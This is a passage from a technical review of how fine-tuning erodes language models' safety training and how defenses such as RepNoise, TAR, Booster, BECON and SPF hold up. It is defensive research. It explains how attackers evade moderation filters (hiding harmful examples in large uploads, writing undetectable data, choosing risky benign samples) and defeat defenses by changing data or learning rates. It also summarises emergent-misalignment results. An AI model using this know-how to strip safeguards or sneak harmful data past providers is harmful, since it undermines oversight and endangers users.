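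These figures assume a good filter, and providers have not always had one. The moderation built into OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. Even an upload of only harmful examples gets past such a filter, so an attacker has little reason to mix in benign data unless they also want the model to do the benign task.

Ratios between 10% and 50% therefore fit a fairly narrow set of cases. They are high for accidental contamination of an ordinary task, though a customer who trained a model on chat logs from a crude role-playing service might reach them. They also suit a deliberate attacker poorly, because a working filter would catch that much harmful data, and if the filter fails, the attacker could use a higher share. They are still useful as stress tests, which is why Entesari and Fazlyab chose p = 0.5.

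A very small share of harmful examples in a very large upload is more worrying, and the standard setup with 1,000 examples can't represent it. The number of false alarms varies more in a larger upload, so an attacker can hide more harmful examples among them. With the same moderation model, about 20 harmful examples in 1,000 would push the number of flagged examples three standard deviations above normal, but in an upload of 10,000 it would take about 63. The harmful share falls from 2% to 0.6% while the number triples, and the Vaccine results suggest that the number matters more when the provider trains for a fixed number of epochs. A provider that removed each flagged example, instead of only watching the total, would be fairly safe, because only about five of the 63 would remain.

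That protection fails if the attacker writes examples that the filter doesn't recognize. Hu and colleagues cite work on designing harmful data to get past moderation. The filter doesn't limit p for such data, so 10% or even 100% becomes realistic again.

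## Do defenses hold when the harmful data come from a different source?

Several defenses prepare a model for an attack using harmful examples that the provider has collected in advance. In most benchmarks, the provider's examples, the attacker's examples and the test questions are separate samples of BeaverTails. A low harmful score may therefore mean only that the defense works when all three come from the same dataset.

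In the Booster experiments, which are typical, the provider has 5,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, and the attacker mixes 100 others into the upload by default. Huang and colleagues describe the two sets as different examples from the same distribution, and measure harm with 1,000 questions from the BeaverTails test set.

Rosati and colleagues gave RepNoise an even easier test. For their main results, they built the defense on the same examples they then used for the attack, though the test questions were new. They call this the best case for the defender.

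### How the defenses use harmful examples

RepNoise, TAR and Booster all act during alignment, and their objectives have similar parts. Let w be the model's weights, f(w) the loss on data the provider wants the model to handle well, and h(w) the average loss on the defender's harmful set. A high h(w) means the model gives the harmful answers a low probability.

RepNoise minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda_1 N(w) - \lambda_2\, h(w)$$

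N(w) measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. Minimizing it scrambles information that later training could use to rebuild harmful answers. The last term directly raises the loss on the harmful answers, and the λs set the weight of each term. Rosati and colleagues apply both of these terms at every layer because they found that raising the loss alone mostly changed the last layers and left the harmful information intact in earlier ones.

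Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They designed it for models with public weights and report that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Huang and colleagues give a simplified form of its objective:

$$f(w) - \lambda\, h\big(w - \alpha \nabla h(w)\big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the model after one simulated step of harmful training, with step size α. TAR is designed to keep the harmful loss high *after* that step. The full method simulates several steps, and its f(w) preserves the model's general abilities.

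Booster minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert}\right)\right]$$

Here f(w) is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and the difference in square brackets is how much one harmful step lowers the harmful loss. Booster therefore needs the harmful loss to fall slowly, but not to be high. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, the Booster model started fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the ordinarily aligned model, but after 2,000 steps its harmful loss was higher. Huang and colleagues had first tried a term like TAR's, but the harmful loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word.

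Nguyen and colleagues' defense, BECON, includes a weighted version of Booster's penalty. It also makes the harmful loss curve sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, which slows gradient descent.

The formulas for all four methods represent harm only through the defender's harmful set, so any protection against other harmful data has to come from what those data have in common with the defender's examples.

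Tuning can also tie a defense to its dataset. Rosati and colleagues chose RepNoise's settings with a grid search and tested several of them against a BeaverTails attack. Doubling the defense's learning rate raised the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.12 to 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, and running the defense for two epochs instead of one raised it to 0.78. Similarly, raising Booster's step size α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased its harmful score from 8.30% to 72.40%. A provider facing unknown data cannot tune against the real attack, and settings that work for BeaverTails may not work for other data.

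The Bayesian Data Scheduler from the previous section avoids part of this problem because it needs no harmful dataset, but it depends on the attack data conflicting with the provider's safety data.

### How much overlap would a defense need?

A rough calculation shows why the similarity between two harmful datasets matters. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on the defender's harmful set and g_A the gradient on the attacker's examples. One small training step of size η on the attacker's examples lowers their loss by about η‖g_A‖². Suppose that a defense blocks all progress in the direction of g_D and does nothing else. If φ is the angle between the two gradients, the same step still lowers the attacker's loss by about

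$$\eta\,\lVert g_A \rVert^2\,(1-\cos^2\varphi)$$

The defense removes 81% of the attacker's progress when the cosine is 0.9 but only 25% when it is 0.5, and the attacker can make up for a 25% loss with a little more training.

This is too pessimistic about real defenses, which compute a new gradient on each batch of harmful examples and so cover many directions. But all of those directions come from the defender's dataset. Measuring the angles between gradients from BeaverTails, PureBad and LAT-Harm would be a low-compute way to predict which defenses should transfer.

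One reason to expect a fair amount of overlap between sources is the earlier finding that training on some harmful examples lowers the loss on unseen ones. But both sets came from the same distribution, so this is weak evidence about other sources. Part of the overlap may have little to do with harm, since training on grade-school math also lowered the loss on harmful examples. A defense could end up suppressing a question-and-answer format that many datasets share.

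Attacks transfer between sources. Fine-tuning on PureBad made models comply with the questions in HEx-PHI, which has a different source. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach a general tendency to comply, not only the answers in the training set. If that tendency depends on a small part of the model, protecting that part might defend against any harmful data.

Booster offers some support for this idea, because it needed few harmful examples. With 50 of them, the harmful score after the attack was 5.10%, close to the 4.00% with 5,000. Fifty examples give fewer than four for each of BeaverTails' 14 categories, so Booster can't have relied on detailed coverage of every kind of harm. Twenty examples were too few, and the score rose to 54.00%, worse than the undefended model's 33.70% in the main experiments. However, the attack data in these runs also came from BeaverTails, so the 50 examples may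 have captured the style of that dataset rather than harm in general.

Defenses also may not transfer between data sources even when attacks do, because a defense has to block every direction in which training makes the model comply, while an attacker needs only one.

### RepNoise against increasingly different data

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise against attack data that differed from the defense data to varying degrees. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and used only harmful examples in the attack. The table shows the scores after an attack with a learning rate of 0.00006. For BeaverTails attacks, the score is the average output of a harmfulness classifier. For toxic text, it is the toxicity score from Perspective API.

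| Defense data | Attack data | Undefended | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1,000 of the same examples | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Half of a BeaverTails sample | 5,000 unseen examples | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| BeaverTails without five categories | 1,000 examples from the withheld crime category | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text from DecodingTrust | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Toxic text from DecodingTrust | BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.43 |

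New examples and new categories from BeaverTails made almost no difference. RepNoise scored between 0.00 and 0.10 on the other four withheld categories (privacy, toxic content, violence and sexually explicit content). This makes it less likely that the main results depended on reusing the attack examples. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of harm, because one BeaverTails answer can fall into several categories, and the withheld and remaining categories share the same annotators and model-written style.

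Changing the task removed most of the protection. The toxic-text attack was nearly as successful on the model with a BeaverTails defense as on the undefended model. At the lowest learning rate, it scored higher on the defended model (0.63) than on the undefended one (0.40).

The defense worked better in the other direction. A model defended with toxic text resisted a BeaverTails attack almost completely at the lowest learning rate (0.05 against 0.47), partly at the middle one, and hardly at all at the highest (0.64 against 0.74). Rosati and colleagues used only 351 examples of toxic text for this defense, but trained on them for four epochs and weighted the loss terms differently than in the BeaverTails defense. The asymmetry could therefore come from these settings rather than the data.

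Toxic continuations differ greatly from harmful question-answering. A provider that expected both would probably include both, so the failure may be weak evidence about ordinary attacks. Rosati and colleagues tested a smaller, more informative change with HEx-PHI.

HEx-PHI has no answers, so they had a model already attacked with BeaverTails write harmful ones, and checked by hand that the answers were unsafe. They then trained the RepNoise model on 100 of these question-answer pairs for 25 epochs, which is only about 50 weight updates at a batch size of 64.

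When the harmful data came from an unfamiliar source, the harmfulness score of the model defended with RepNoise rose to 0.74. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples left it at 0.06. Both attacks used the same training settings, so the data must account for the difference. The results seem to show that RepNoise protects against BeaverTails but fails against an unfamiliar source, which is roughly what Rosati and colleagues conclude.

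But the comparison doesn't include an undefended model. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that 100 random BeaverTails examples barely affected the undefended model, raising its score from 0.04 to 0.06 under settings modeled on those of Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The low score after the BeaverTails attack may therefore mean only that the attack was too weak to break any model. The HEx-PHI pairs had also passed a hand check, while the BeaverTails examples were a random draw that probably included mild ones. So the gap between 0.06 and 0.74 doesn't separate the failure of the defense from the difference in attack strength.

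A follow-up gives better evidence that the defense data matter. When Rosati and colleagues extended the defense with 230 other HEx-PHI examples and raised the learning rate 15-fold, the score after the HEx-PHI attack fell to 0.01. The provider could stop this attack, but only after training the defense on data from the same source. The low score calls for some caution, because in a few of their other runs a model that scored 0.00 no longer wrote fluent text.

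In the appendix, they do not consider the failure on unfamiliar domains a major limitation, because neural networks generally do worse on data unlike their training data. In the main text, however, they say the method is limited because defenders are unlikely to have examples that overlap much with the attacker's. The second view is more relevant to a provider. A defense that requires a sample of the attack in advance is useful against public datasets, but an attacker can always write new examples.

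### BECON against PureBad

Nguyen and colleagues ran a milder version of the same test for BECON, in the fine-tuning service setting. They still built the defense on BeaverTails but took the attack examples from PureBad. The uploaded dataset had 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, so it contained all 100 PureBad pairs. The rest of the setup stayed the same, including the 699 test questions from BeaverTails.

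| Benign task | HS, undefended | HS, BECON | FA, undefended | FA, BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 15.79% | 2.73% | 92.78% | 93.00% |
| AG News | 14.50% | 2.96% | 86.47% | 87.70% |
| GSM8K | 11.30% | 2.48% | 11.63% | 15.33% |

BECON removed about four-fifths of the harmful answers on every task without reducing accuracy. Testing whether the new source weakened it requires a comparison with the same attack using BeaverTails examples, which Nguyen and colleagues report at p = 0.1 only for GSM8K. Their BeaverTails results for SST-2 and AG News use p = 0.2, where BECON scored 11.16% and 13.59%. Those scores are much higher than its PureBad scores, but the upload also contained twice as many harmful examples.

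The GSM8K comparison is the only clean one.

| Attack data at p = 0.1, GSM8K | HS, undefended | HS, BECON |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.59% | 2.20% |
| PureBad | 11.30% | 2.48% |

BECON's score was 0.28 points higher with PureBad, which is about two answers out of 699. That is well within the noise, so BECON showed no measurable loss of protection.

In the undefended column, PureBad was the weaker attack, although the comparison in an earlier section suggested that it does more damage per example than BeaverTails. One likely reason is that the test questions came from BeaverTails, so training on BeaverTails prepares a model for them more directly than training on PureBad does. An attack may therefore look milder than it is when its data and the test questions come from different sources.

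The attack was also mild in absolute terms, since even without a defense the model gave harmful answers to at most 16% of the test questions. The same 100 examples did far more damage in Qi, Zeng and colleagues' experiments, which used them alone and trained all of the model's weights at a higher learning rate. BECON may well resist a stronger PureBad attack too, but this experiment didn't test one. Because PureBad has only 100 examples, it can't make up more than 10% of a 1,000-example training set unless the attacker repeats some of them.

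Nguyen and colleagues ran only BECON and the undefended baseline against PureBad. The BeaverTails table for GSM8K at p = 0.1 also includes Booster (2.91%), Lisa (3.82%) and Vaccine (13.07%). Without their PureBad scores, we can't tell whether BECON transfers better than they do. Booster might have done just as well, because its penalty is very similar to part of BECON's objective.

The change of source was also fairly small, because PureBad and BeaverTails partly share their origin. BECON had trained on nearly 5,000 BeaverTails examples, while RepNoise failed against HEx-PHI after training on 10,000. The outcomes could differ because of the defense, the attack data or the much stronger fine-tuning in Rosati and colleagues' experiment. LAT-Harm, the stronger of the two harmful sources in the GradShield experiments, would be a harder and more informative test of both defenses.

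### Is it the data or the training settings?

Researchers who attack a published defense often use both new data and stronger training, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. The best-known critique of these defenses, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), concerns how people evaluate them and includes several case studies of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues summarize the paper as evidence that TAR and RepNoise fail under some attacks.

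Qi, Wei and colleagues "caution against over-reliance on such methods in their current state". They recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models they have tested rigorously. By that standard, the claim that RepNoise resists harmful fine-tuning is too broad. A defensible version would need to name the dataset, learning rates and number of epochs.

The paper also affected how later researchers build their data. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, took their attack examples from a version of BeaverTails that Qi, Wei and colleagues had filtered, to avoid the overlap between the dataset's splits.

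Other experiments help separate the causes by changing the training settings while still taking the harmful data from BeaverTails. Nguyen and colleagues let an attacker with full access train Llama-2-7B on harmful examples only. The table shows the harmful score after different numbers of epochs.

| Defense | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63% | 54.51% | 55.08% | 54.94% |
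| RepNoise | 13.02% | 15.74% | 43.35% | 55.79% |
| Vaccine | 1.57% | 30.04% | 55.08% | 59.37% |
| Booster | 1.43% | 24.32% | 48.78% | 51.93% |
| BECON | 1.00% | 27.47% | 50.21% | 52.50% |

Every defense failed against data from the same source as its own training data when the attacker trained for more epochs on the same examples. A higher learning rate had the same effect. At five epochs, RepNoise's score was 13.02% with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 54.51% with 0.0001.

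TAR's result looks especially bad given the original claim that it survives hundreds of steps. But the paper that introduced TAR applied it to restricting weaponization knowledge as well as to harmful requests, and Nguyen and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline, chose the settings themselves. TAR may perform below its best when competitors set it up, so this row is better evidence that TAR is hard to use than that it cannot work.

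Rosati and colleagues also broke RepNoise with BeaverTails alone by raising the learning rate. After an attack with 10,000 examples, the score was 0.12 at a learning rate of 0.00008 and 0.74 at 0.0003. The HEx-PHI attack also reached 0.74, but at a much lower learning rate, so changing either the learning rate or the data can be enough to defeat RepNoise.

The random seed, which controls details such as the order in which the model sees the examples, can also change which defense looks better. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch attack with three seeds. RepNoise scored 15.74%, 44.35% and 36.91% (lower is better), while BECON's scores all fell between 24.57% and 27.47%. RepNoise had appeared to be the better defense in the single-seed comparison, but BECON had the lower average across the three seeds (25.55% against 32.33%).

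Rosati and colleagues had found the same instability. RepNoise withstood three epochs of training at a learning rate of 0.00008 with one seed but failed after one epoch with another. They attributed the instability to the method's sensitivity to its settings and did not report averages over seeds in their main results.

If changing the seed can shift RepNoise's score by nearly 30 points, a single run with a different dataset can't reliably show a difference of that size. The failure on toxic text is fairly convincing because it is large and consistent across three learning rates. The HEx-PHI result is less convincing because it comes from one run per dataset.

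Using the same dataset for defense and attack is not enough to make RepNoise work in the fine-tuning service setting either. Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with BeaverTails for both. With SST-2 and p = 0.1, its harmful score was 32.10%, against 33.70% for the undefended model. With GSM8K, it did slightly worse than the undefended model, at 16.60% against 14.80%. Huang and colleagues used a base model they had aligned themselves, whereas Rosati and colleagues started from Meta's chat model and trained the attack for one epoch. Either difference, or settings that did not suit the new setup, could explain the poor results.

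### How the developers of defenses responded

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues call the failures of TAR and RepNoise "corner attack cases". They say research on alignment-stage defenses is still necessary, but concede that these defenses may face more unpredictable and sophisticated attacks because the defenses assume so little about what the defender can do.

Continuing the research is reasonable, but the phrase understates the problem for models with public weights, because an attacker can keep trying combinations of data and settings until one works. A higher learning rate is an obvious one to try. An unusual setting that defeats a defense is a minor problem only if the attacker is unlikely to find it.

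The phrase fits a fine-tuning service better, because a customer who controls only the data cannot exploit a defense's sensitivity to the learning rate or number of epochs. Cross-source tests therefore matter most for fine-tuning services, where most benchmarks omit them, while tests of many training settings matter most for open weights.

Rosati and colleagues largely accept the criticism of RepNoise. They say it "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence", since an attacker who searches thoroughly for good settings can still succeed. They expect a better search for defense settings and larger defensive datasets to improve it. Larger datasets could also help with new sources, as the HEx-PHI follow-up suggests, but they are expensive to collect because RepNoise needs a safe answer paired with every harmful one. Rosati also led the 2024 paper *Defending Against Reverse Preference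 Attacks Is Difficult*, which Huang and colleagues cite together with the critique by Qi, Wei and colleagues.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims that TAR is the first method to be robust under the red-teaming evaluation used in the paper. This claim is narrower than the title suggests, and it leaves open how TAR performs under other evaluations. In the acknowledgments, Tamirisa and colleagues thank five of the researchers who later wrote the critique, including Qi and Wei, for useful discussions.

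### Data that are wrong in a narrow way

All of these tests use data that openly teach harmful behavior, through harmful answers or toxic text. Training on examples with a narrow fault can also make a model unsafe. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to code. A defender's harmful set drawn from BeaverTails contains no such examples, and an aligned model may not refuse to write the code in the first place, which is why Rosati and colleagues dropped malicious code from their attacks. The harmful score could also miss the damage, because it counts unsafe answers to harmful requests and this model misbehaved on ordinary questions. A low harmful score after a BeaverTails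 or PureBad attack is therefore no evidence that a defense works against data of this kind.

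## Do defenses hold when the training data are entirely benign?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer uploads no harmful examples. This is a hard case for the defenses in the previous section, which prepare a model for harmful training data. The best results so far come from methods that restrict how fine-tuning can change the model's response to harmful prompts. Many benchmarks can't show this advantage because they test benign fine-tuning on SST-2, which does little damage to refusals.

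### One epoch of ordinary instructions

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on the instruction collections Alpaca and Dolly. They also attached an image encoder to Llama-2 and trained the combined model on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of instructions about images. For Llama-2 they used the officially recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.00002. The table shows the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst grade.

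| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the increases.

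Benign fine-tuning did much less damage to Llama-2 than 100 harmful examples, which led to a harmfulness rate of 80.0%, but the damage was concentrated in a minority of answers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the model's average grade from 1.05 to 1.79 on the scale from 1 to 5. If 16.1% of the answers got a 5, meaning full compliance with about one harmful request in six, the others averaged about 1.17, so most were still close to clear refusals.

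Some categories of request were also more affected than others, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones for both models and all the benign datasets. Qi and colleagues suspect that the developers' safety data or the pre-training text covered the categories unevenly. A provider whose safety test leaves out the weak categories could miss most of the damage.

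They suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with refusing. If forgetting were the only cause, any new task should do similar damage. If helpfulness conflicts with refusing, open-ended instructions should do more damage than sentiment labels, and the other experiments in this section mostly show that pattern.

### Why the Vaccine experiments found little damage

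In a footnote to the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning without harmful data could not efficiently break alignment on any of the three datasets or at any of the sample sizes they tried. In an appendix, they dispute Qi and colleagues' conclusion and argue that whether benign fine-tuning breaks alignment depends on the model and the dataset.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Qi and colleagues claimed a consistent loss of safety only for the cases they had evaluated, which did not include SST-2 or GSM8K. The experiments also used different starting models, task data and scorers.

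Qi and colleagues started from a chat model that almost never complied with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues started from a base model that they had aligned with 2,000 examples. Their tables give a harmful score (the share of test questions answered unsafely) before customer fine-tuning only for the model aligned with Vaccine. That score was 43.8% before fine-tuning and 42.4% after fine-tuning on 1,000 benign SST-2 examples, a change well within the noise for 500 test questions. This model had fewer refusals to lose than the one Qi and colleagues used.

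A weak starting model can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Booster experiments, a better-aligned Llama-2-7B gave almost entirely safe answers before benign SST-2 training and still had a harmful score of only 1.30% afterward.

The task data probably matter more. SST-2 trains a model to reply "positive" or "negative", not to fulfil requests. It can even lower the harmful score only because the model learns to answer in single words. The score of the unaligned Llama-2-7B fell this way from 72.6% before any fine-tuning to about 34% after SST-2 alone.

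Fine-tuning on math problems weakens safety more than training on sentiment labels but less than training on open-ended instructions. In the GuardSpace experiments, fine-tuning on GSM8K with no harmful examples raised the harmful score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model Qi and colleagues had used, from 2.4% to 8.8%. In the SPF experiments, five epochs of training on GSM8K raised the attack success rates of three newer chat models by 2 to 6 points. By comparison, the increases for Llama-2-7B-Chat on instruction data were 12 to 19 points.

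The results also differ because the papers use different scorers. The moderation model in the Vaccine paper can mark an opinionated answer as unsafe, which raises every model's harmfulness score and makes a small loss of refusals harder to see. The GPT-4 judge in Qi and colleagues' experiments counted an answer as harmful only if it received the worst grade.

A p = 0 column on SST-2 is therefore a weak test of whether a defense protects against benign data. In the Vaccine paper, the aligned models had harmful scores between 42.4% and 54.4% in that column. The highest score came from a baseline that should have had the least benign damage, because it penalizes outputs that depart from the aligned model's. The differences probably reflect how each method was implemented and how well its starting model was aligned. The column is useful for showing whether a defense hurts accuracy for honest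 customers, but a defense that offered no protection against benign damage could still look good in it.

### Some benign examples do far more damage than others

Qi and colleagues warned that an attacker might look for the benign datasets that damage safety the most. Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson showed in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) that such data exist. A model fine-tuned on 100 benign examples that they had selected for risk complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on randomly selected benign data. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or math questions.

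Zihan Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter!* that fine-tuning on 100 outliers from benign datasets severely weakened safety. They tested the attack on seven models and report that most existing mitigations failed against it.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, removed the riskiest examples from Alpaca or Dolly instead of training only on them. They fine-tuned four chat models, ranging from 4 to 27 billion parameters, on the remaining data and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table averages their results over the four models. Bi-Anchoring is the selection method from He, Xia and Henderson, and SOT is a more recent filter.

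| Examples removed before training | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 46.4% |
| Random 20% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| 20% ranked riskiest by Bi-Anchoring | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| 20% ranked riskiest by SOT | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| 20% ranked riskiest by DataShield | 13.4% | 10.6% |

On Alpaca, removing examples at random lowered the ASR by only 2.5 points, so having less training data explains little of the benefit of filtering. Removing the fifth that DataShield ranked riskiest cut the ASR by about two-thirds. A small part of an ordinary dataset can therefore cause most of the damage to a model's safety.

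The older filters were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they scored the examples without access to the models that were later fine-tuned. When Wu and colleagues gave them that access on Dolly, the average fell from 21.2% to 16.3% for SOT and from 26.3% to 19.8% for Bi-Anchoring. DataShield still did better, using scores computed from three other models. The main comparison doesn't list each model's ASR before fine-tuning, so some of the remaining harmful answers may not come from the training data.

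These datasets may also not be entirely benign. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, and a few hundred questionable ones would be easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues illustrate their scoring with a response whose risk peaks at the word "bomb". If the filters mostly find examples of that kind, part of the damage attributed to benign data comes from harmful fine-tuning at a very low mixing ratio. But the lists and math questions that He, Xia and Henderson found suggest that such examples don't explain all of the damage.

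These results also help to interpret the Alpaca sweep by Goel and colleagues (discussed earlier), which had no run at p = 0. Phi-3-medium reached an ASR of 62.0% on Alpaca alone. The smaller Phi-3.5-mini scored 63% to 70% in their experiments with 1% to 9% harmful data, so Alpaca itself may have done much of the damage to that model. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, scored 32.1% on Alpaca alone, far below the 87% or more that Goel and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-3B with harmful data. The comparison is only a rough guide because the models and training settings differ.

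### Which defenses help?

Mixing refusals into the training data helps somewhat. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more than 250 brought no clear further benefit. All three rates are about four times the model's 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

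The GuardSpace experiments compare more methods, and the table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on GSM8K with no harmful examples. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the uploaded training data. BackdoorAlign does the same but attaches a secret trigger to the safety examples, and the provider later adds that trigger to users' prompts.

| Defense | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
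| Chat model before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| None | 8.8% | 24.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 24.6% |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| SafeInstr | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| Lisa, aligned version | 14.4% | 20.0% |
| Lisa, base version | 39.6% | 20.4% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 23.2% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 26.0% |

GuardSpace and AsFT kept the harmful score at about the original chat model's level, and the model still learned the task. Nearly all the harmful scores in the paper are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests that the test had about 250 questions. GuardSpace and AsFT would then differ by one answer, and the undefended model would have given only 16 more unsafe answers than the original chat model. The test is too small to rank the good defenses, though it can separate them from bad ones.

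Both versions of Lisa did worse than no defense. The base version's harmful score was higher with no harmful data (39.6%) than at p = 0.2 (31.2%), so the harm probably came from the method or its starting model, not from the uploaded data.

On entirely benign data, Safe LoRA's results are identical to those of the undefended model, which suggests that its repair step changed nothing. It does lower the harmful score, from 40.8% to 22.8%, when 5% of the training data are harmful (p = 0.05). The repair may act only when fine-tuning has moved the weights far in an unsafe direction, in which case it would miss the slower erosion of safety from benign data.

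The SPF experiments are a harder test because the undefended models lost more safety. The team trained three chat models on GSM8K or on a dataset for writing SQL queries. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI after five epochs. DeepAlign, the strongest of the four earlier defenses compared, adds safety examples in which a refusal follows the opening words of a harmful answer.

| Model | Task | Before | No defense | DeepAlign | SPF |
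|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.5% | 7.6% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQL | 1.5% | 28.5% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 23.6% | 29.4% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | SQL | 23.6% | 34.5% | 20.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 12.1% | 14.5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQL | 12.1% | 27.0% | 13.9% | 1.5% |

(For the undefended Qwen model on SQL, the paper gives 27.0% in one table and 21.8% in another.)

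DeepAlign's protection weakened with more training. On SQL, the ASR of the Llama model was 10.8% after five epochs and 25.0% after 20, compared with 45.0% for the undefended model. SPF improved safety without blocking learning, which was a common problem on GSM8K in an earlier section. The Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.7% to 84.7% with SPF and to 84.9% without it. Its SQL score rose from 0.264 to 0.980 with SPF and to 0.983 without it.

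Since SPF only blocks changes that conflict with safety, it should leave a model about as safe as it was. It did so with harmful training data, where Mistral's ASR ended at 24.0%, but with benign data the same model's ASR fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. The team notes that some benign updates agree with the safety direction, and SPF leaves those in place, so they could strengthen refusals. But the models may also have started to refuse harmless requests, which wouldn't show up in their scores on math, SQL and general knowledge.

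### Why looking for harm can miss the damage

A benign upload contains no harmful content for a moderation filter to detect. The moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested in their survey wrongly flagged a few harmless examples, but there is no reason to expect those to be the ones that weaken refusals, so removing them would be much like removing examples at random. DataShield does better because it measures how closely each example resembles unsafe answers in the internal activations of several models, rather than whether the example is harmful. It discards a fifth of the customer's data, although in Wu and colleagues' tests a general measure of helpfulness fell only from 68.1% to 67.7%.

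Defenses such as Booster, TAR and RepNoise have a related weakness. They make it harder for training to lower the loss on harmful answers, but benign data may do their damage by another route. Let g_S be the gradient of the loss on refusals and g_B the gradient on the customer's benign examples. One small training step with learning rate η changes the refusal loss by about

$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\, g_S \cdot g_B$$

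If the two gradients oppose each other, the loss rises and refusals become less likely, even if the harmful loss hardly changes. The SPF paper measured the angle between these gradients while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on math and code. The angle varied from step to step, and the gradients often opposed each other. The conflict at each step was small, but small conflicts accumulate over training, which fits the steady rise in ASR over 5, 10 and 20 epochs.

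Defenses trained on harmful examples could still help if benign and harmful training weaken refusals along the same directions in weight space. They might, since in the SPF experiments ten directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient in the Llama model, compared with 45% of the math gradient and 35% of the code gradient. If refusals depend on so few directions, a defense that protects those directions should work against any data. The comparisons in this section leave out Booster, TAR and RepNoise, so they can't settle whether defenses trained on harmful examples help against benign data.

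Limits on how the weights may change don't depend on the content of the upload. If W is a layer's weight matrix, x its input on a harmful prompt and ΔW the change from fine-tuning, the layer's output on that prompt changes by

$$(W+\Delta W)\,x - W x = \Delta W\, x$$

GuardSpace restricts the weight change ΔW so that its product with inputs collected from several hundred harmful prompts is zero. The restriction holds whether the model is fine-tuned on harmful answers or on math problems. It is exact only for the collected inputs and their linear combinations, so protection on other prompts depends on how well the sample covers them. In one test on GSM8K, the harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

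SPF applies the same idea to the gradient. When the benign and safety gradients conflict, it removes the part of the benign update that lies along the main safety directions. The team proves that the refusal loss can then rise by no more than

$$\frac{L_s\,\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

in one step, where g is the remaining update and L_s measures how sharply the refusal loss curves. An ordinary update can raise the loss in proportion to η, and a corrected one only in proportion to η², which is far smaller at typical learning rates. The proof assumes that the correction removes the conflict completely and that training uses plain gradient descent. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update and can bring back some of the conflict.

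Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model doesn't always work. In the Vaccine experiments at p = 0, EWC reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 94.2% to 88.6%, and the penalty on changed outputs reduced it to 85.8%. Neither had a lower harmful score than the undefended model. GuardSpace and SPF, which gave better results in their own experiments, block changes in particular directions that they compute from harmful requests.

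### Are poor training settings to blame?

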